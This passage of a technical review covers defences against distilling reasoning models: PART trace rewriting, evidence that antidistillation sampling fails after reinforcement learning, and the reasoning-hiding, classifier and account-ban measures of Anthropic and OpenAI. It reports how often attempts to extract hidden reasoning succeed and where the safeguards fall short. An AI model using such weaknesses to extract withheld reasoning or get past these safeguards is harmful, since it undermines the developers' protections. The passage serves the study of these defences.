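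Both methods alter tokens while the teacher is still generating its reasoning trace, so a bad token early on can cause errors in the teacher's own later reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rewriting the trace after the teacher has finished. The final answer doesn't change, so the teacher loses no accuracy.

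Their method, PART, makes two changes. The first removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Students give these words low probabilities, and unlikely tokens have a large influence on training. If a student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient on its logits has a length of 0.51 when the first token is the target and 1.12 when the third is. Removing the self-talk therefore changes the training signal considerably but removes little mathematical content, although it may make it harder for a reader to see where the model changed its approach.

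PART then puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People often read arguments in this order, as in textbooks, where a lemma comes before its proof. But a student model that learns this order has to produce each result before working it out.

Ding and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate example rewrites by GPT-4o. They estimated that it would add about 4% to the computation a large reasoning model uses. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.17% after training on original traces and 46.88% after training on rewritten ones. They report this in the abstract as a 13.5% degradation, which is a relative figure. The absolute drop is 7.3 percentage points, or roughly two of the contest's 30 problems, so a copier would still get a capable student.

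PART's versions of the traces give readers much more of the original content than summaries do. Ding and colleagues split the original traces into sentences or steps and searched for close matches to each one. They found matches for 91% of them in PART's versions and 18% in the summaries. In a survey with 31 responses, most people judged PART's versions about as informative as the originals.

PART's rewriting changes the distribution of the text that a copier collects, although PART doesn't calculate or limit a divergence. A developer who later tests a suspect model should therefore score it on rewritten traces, because a student model would have learned from those.

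### What remains after reinforcement learning

The student accuracies reported so far were measured immediately after distillation, but developers of reasoning models usually continue with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the effect of antidistillation sampling persists after this stage.

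Javaheri and colleagues distilled a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters into a student with 0.5 billion, using three strengths of antidistillation sampling that lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. The defence reduced the students' accuracy immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, however, the students from the two milder settings performed almost as well as a student of the undefended teacher, and better than a student trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting caused lasting damage, but it also made the teacher useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues doubted that a developer would accept even the 10% loss.

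The two stages of training move the student towards different targets. Training on sampled text minimises forward KL from the teacher, so the student learns whatever changes the defence made to that text. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, however the student learned to produce them. Javaheri and colleagues show that, when reinforcement learning also rewards varied answers, it amounts to minimising reverse KL from an ideal teacher that favours all correct answers equally. That target does not depend on the real teacher's altered text. On this account, distillation mainly has to get the student to solve some new problems occasionally, so that reinforcement learning has correct answers to reward.

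The chosen student was not a demanding test of how much a defence can take from a copier. These are average accuracies on three maths tests, with no defence in place:

| Student | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

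The defence experiment used the first of these models, where distillation added only 1.3 points to what reinforcement learning achieved alone, so even a defence that cancelled the whole benefit would have been hard to detect. A test on the Llama or Gemma model, where distillation added six or seven points, would have been more informative. Frontier models are also hundreds of times larger than those tested, and the experiments covered only mathematics. The results still give good reason to test any such defence both before and after reinforcement learning.

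### What developers have deployed

Commercial developers rely mainly on withholding the reasoning. Customers typically receive the answer with a summary of the reasoning, or with none.

A student learns less from summaries than from full reasoning. 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reported a test in which a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before distillation, these results don't show how much it gained from the summaries. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, described a similar comparison by OpenAI on coding and defensive security tasks. Students given exact traces still outperformed those given summaries after a light round of reinforcement learning, though a longer round might have narrowed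 the gap.

Withholding a model's reasoning works only if copiers can't extract it in other ways. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) presented new measures against this and gave early evidence that they had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to 许, the measures work at three levels.

Anthropic first restricts access to the reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. According to Anthropic's help pages, some newer models also return their reasoning in encrypted blocks that only the account that created them, or a linked account, can use. A distiller whose account Anthropic bans therefore can't easily continue the same transcripts from another account.

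Classifiers in two stages then screen for and block attempts to extract the reasoning, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. If one request in 10,000 were an extraction attempt, classifiers with a 0.1% rate would block about ten honest requests for every attempt.

Finally, Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to distill its models. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block, even by mistake. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. It says it has lost meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away.

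The 90 to 99% figure concerns reasoning and not ordinary answers, since Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". The figure also can't include distillers Anthropic hasn't noticed. A student model's ability doesn't fall in proportion to its data, either. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that tens of thousands of traces can be enough to pass on reasoning skills, and 1% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged in February would be 160,000, though some of those may not have contained reasoning.

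OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a similar mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reported that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objected to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for those tokens and may need them to catch an AI agent going wrong before it does something destructive.

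In the measures reported from their posts, the two companies control who can read the reasoning, screen requests and replies, and act against accounts. None of these measures uses output divergence, and the model's output distribution can stay the same. Customers therefore avoid the garbled reasoning and lost accuracy that come with the sampling defences, but when the reasoning is hidden, outside auditors also lose the text they need to recognise models trained on a reasoning model's outputs.
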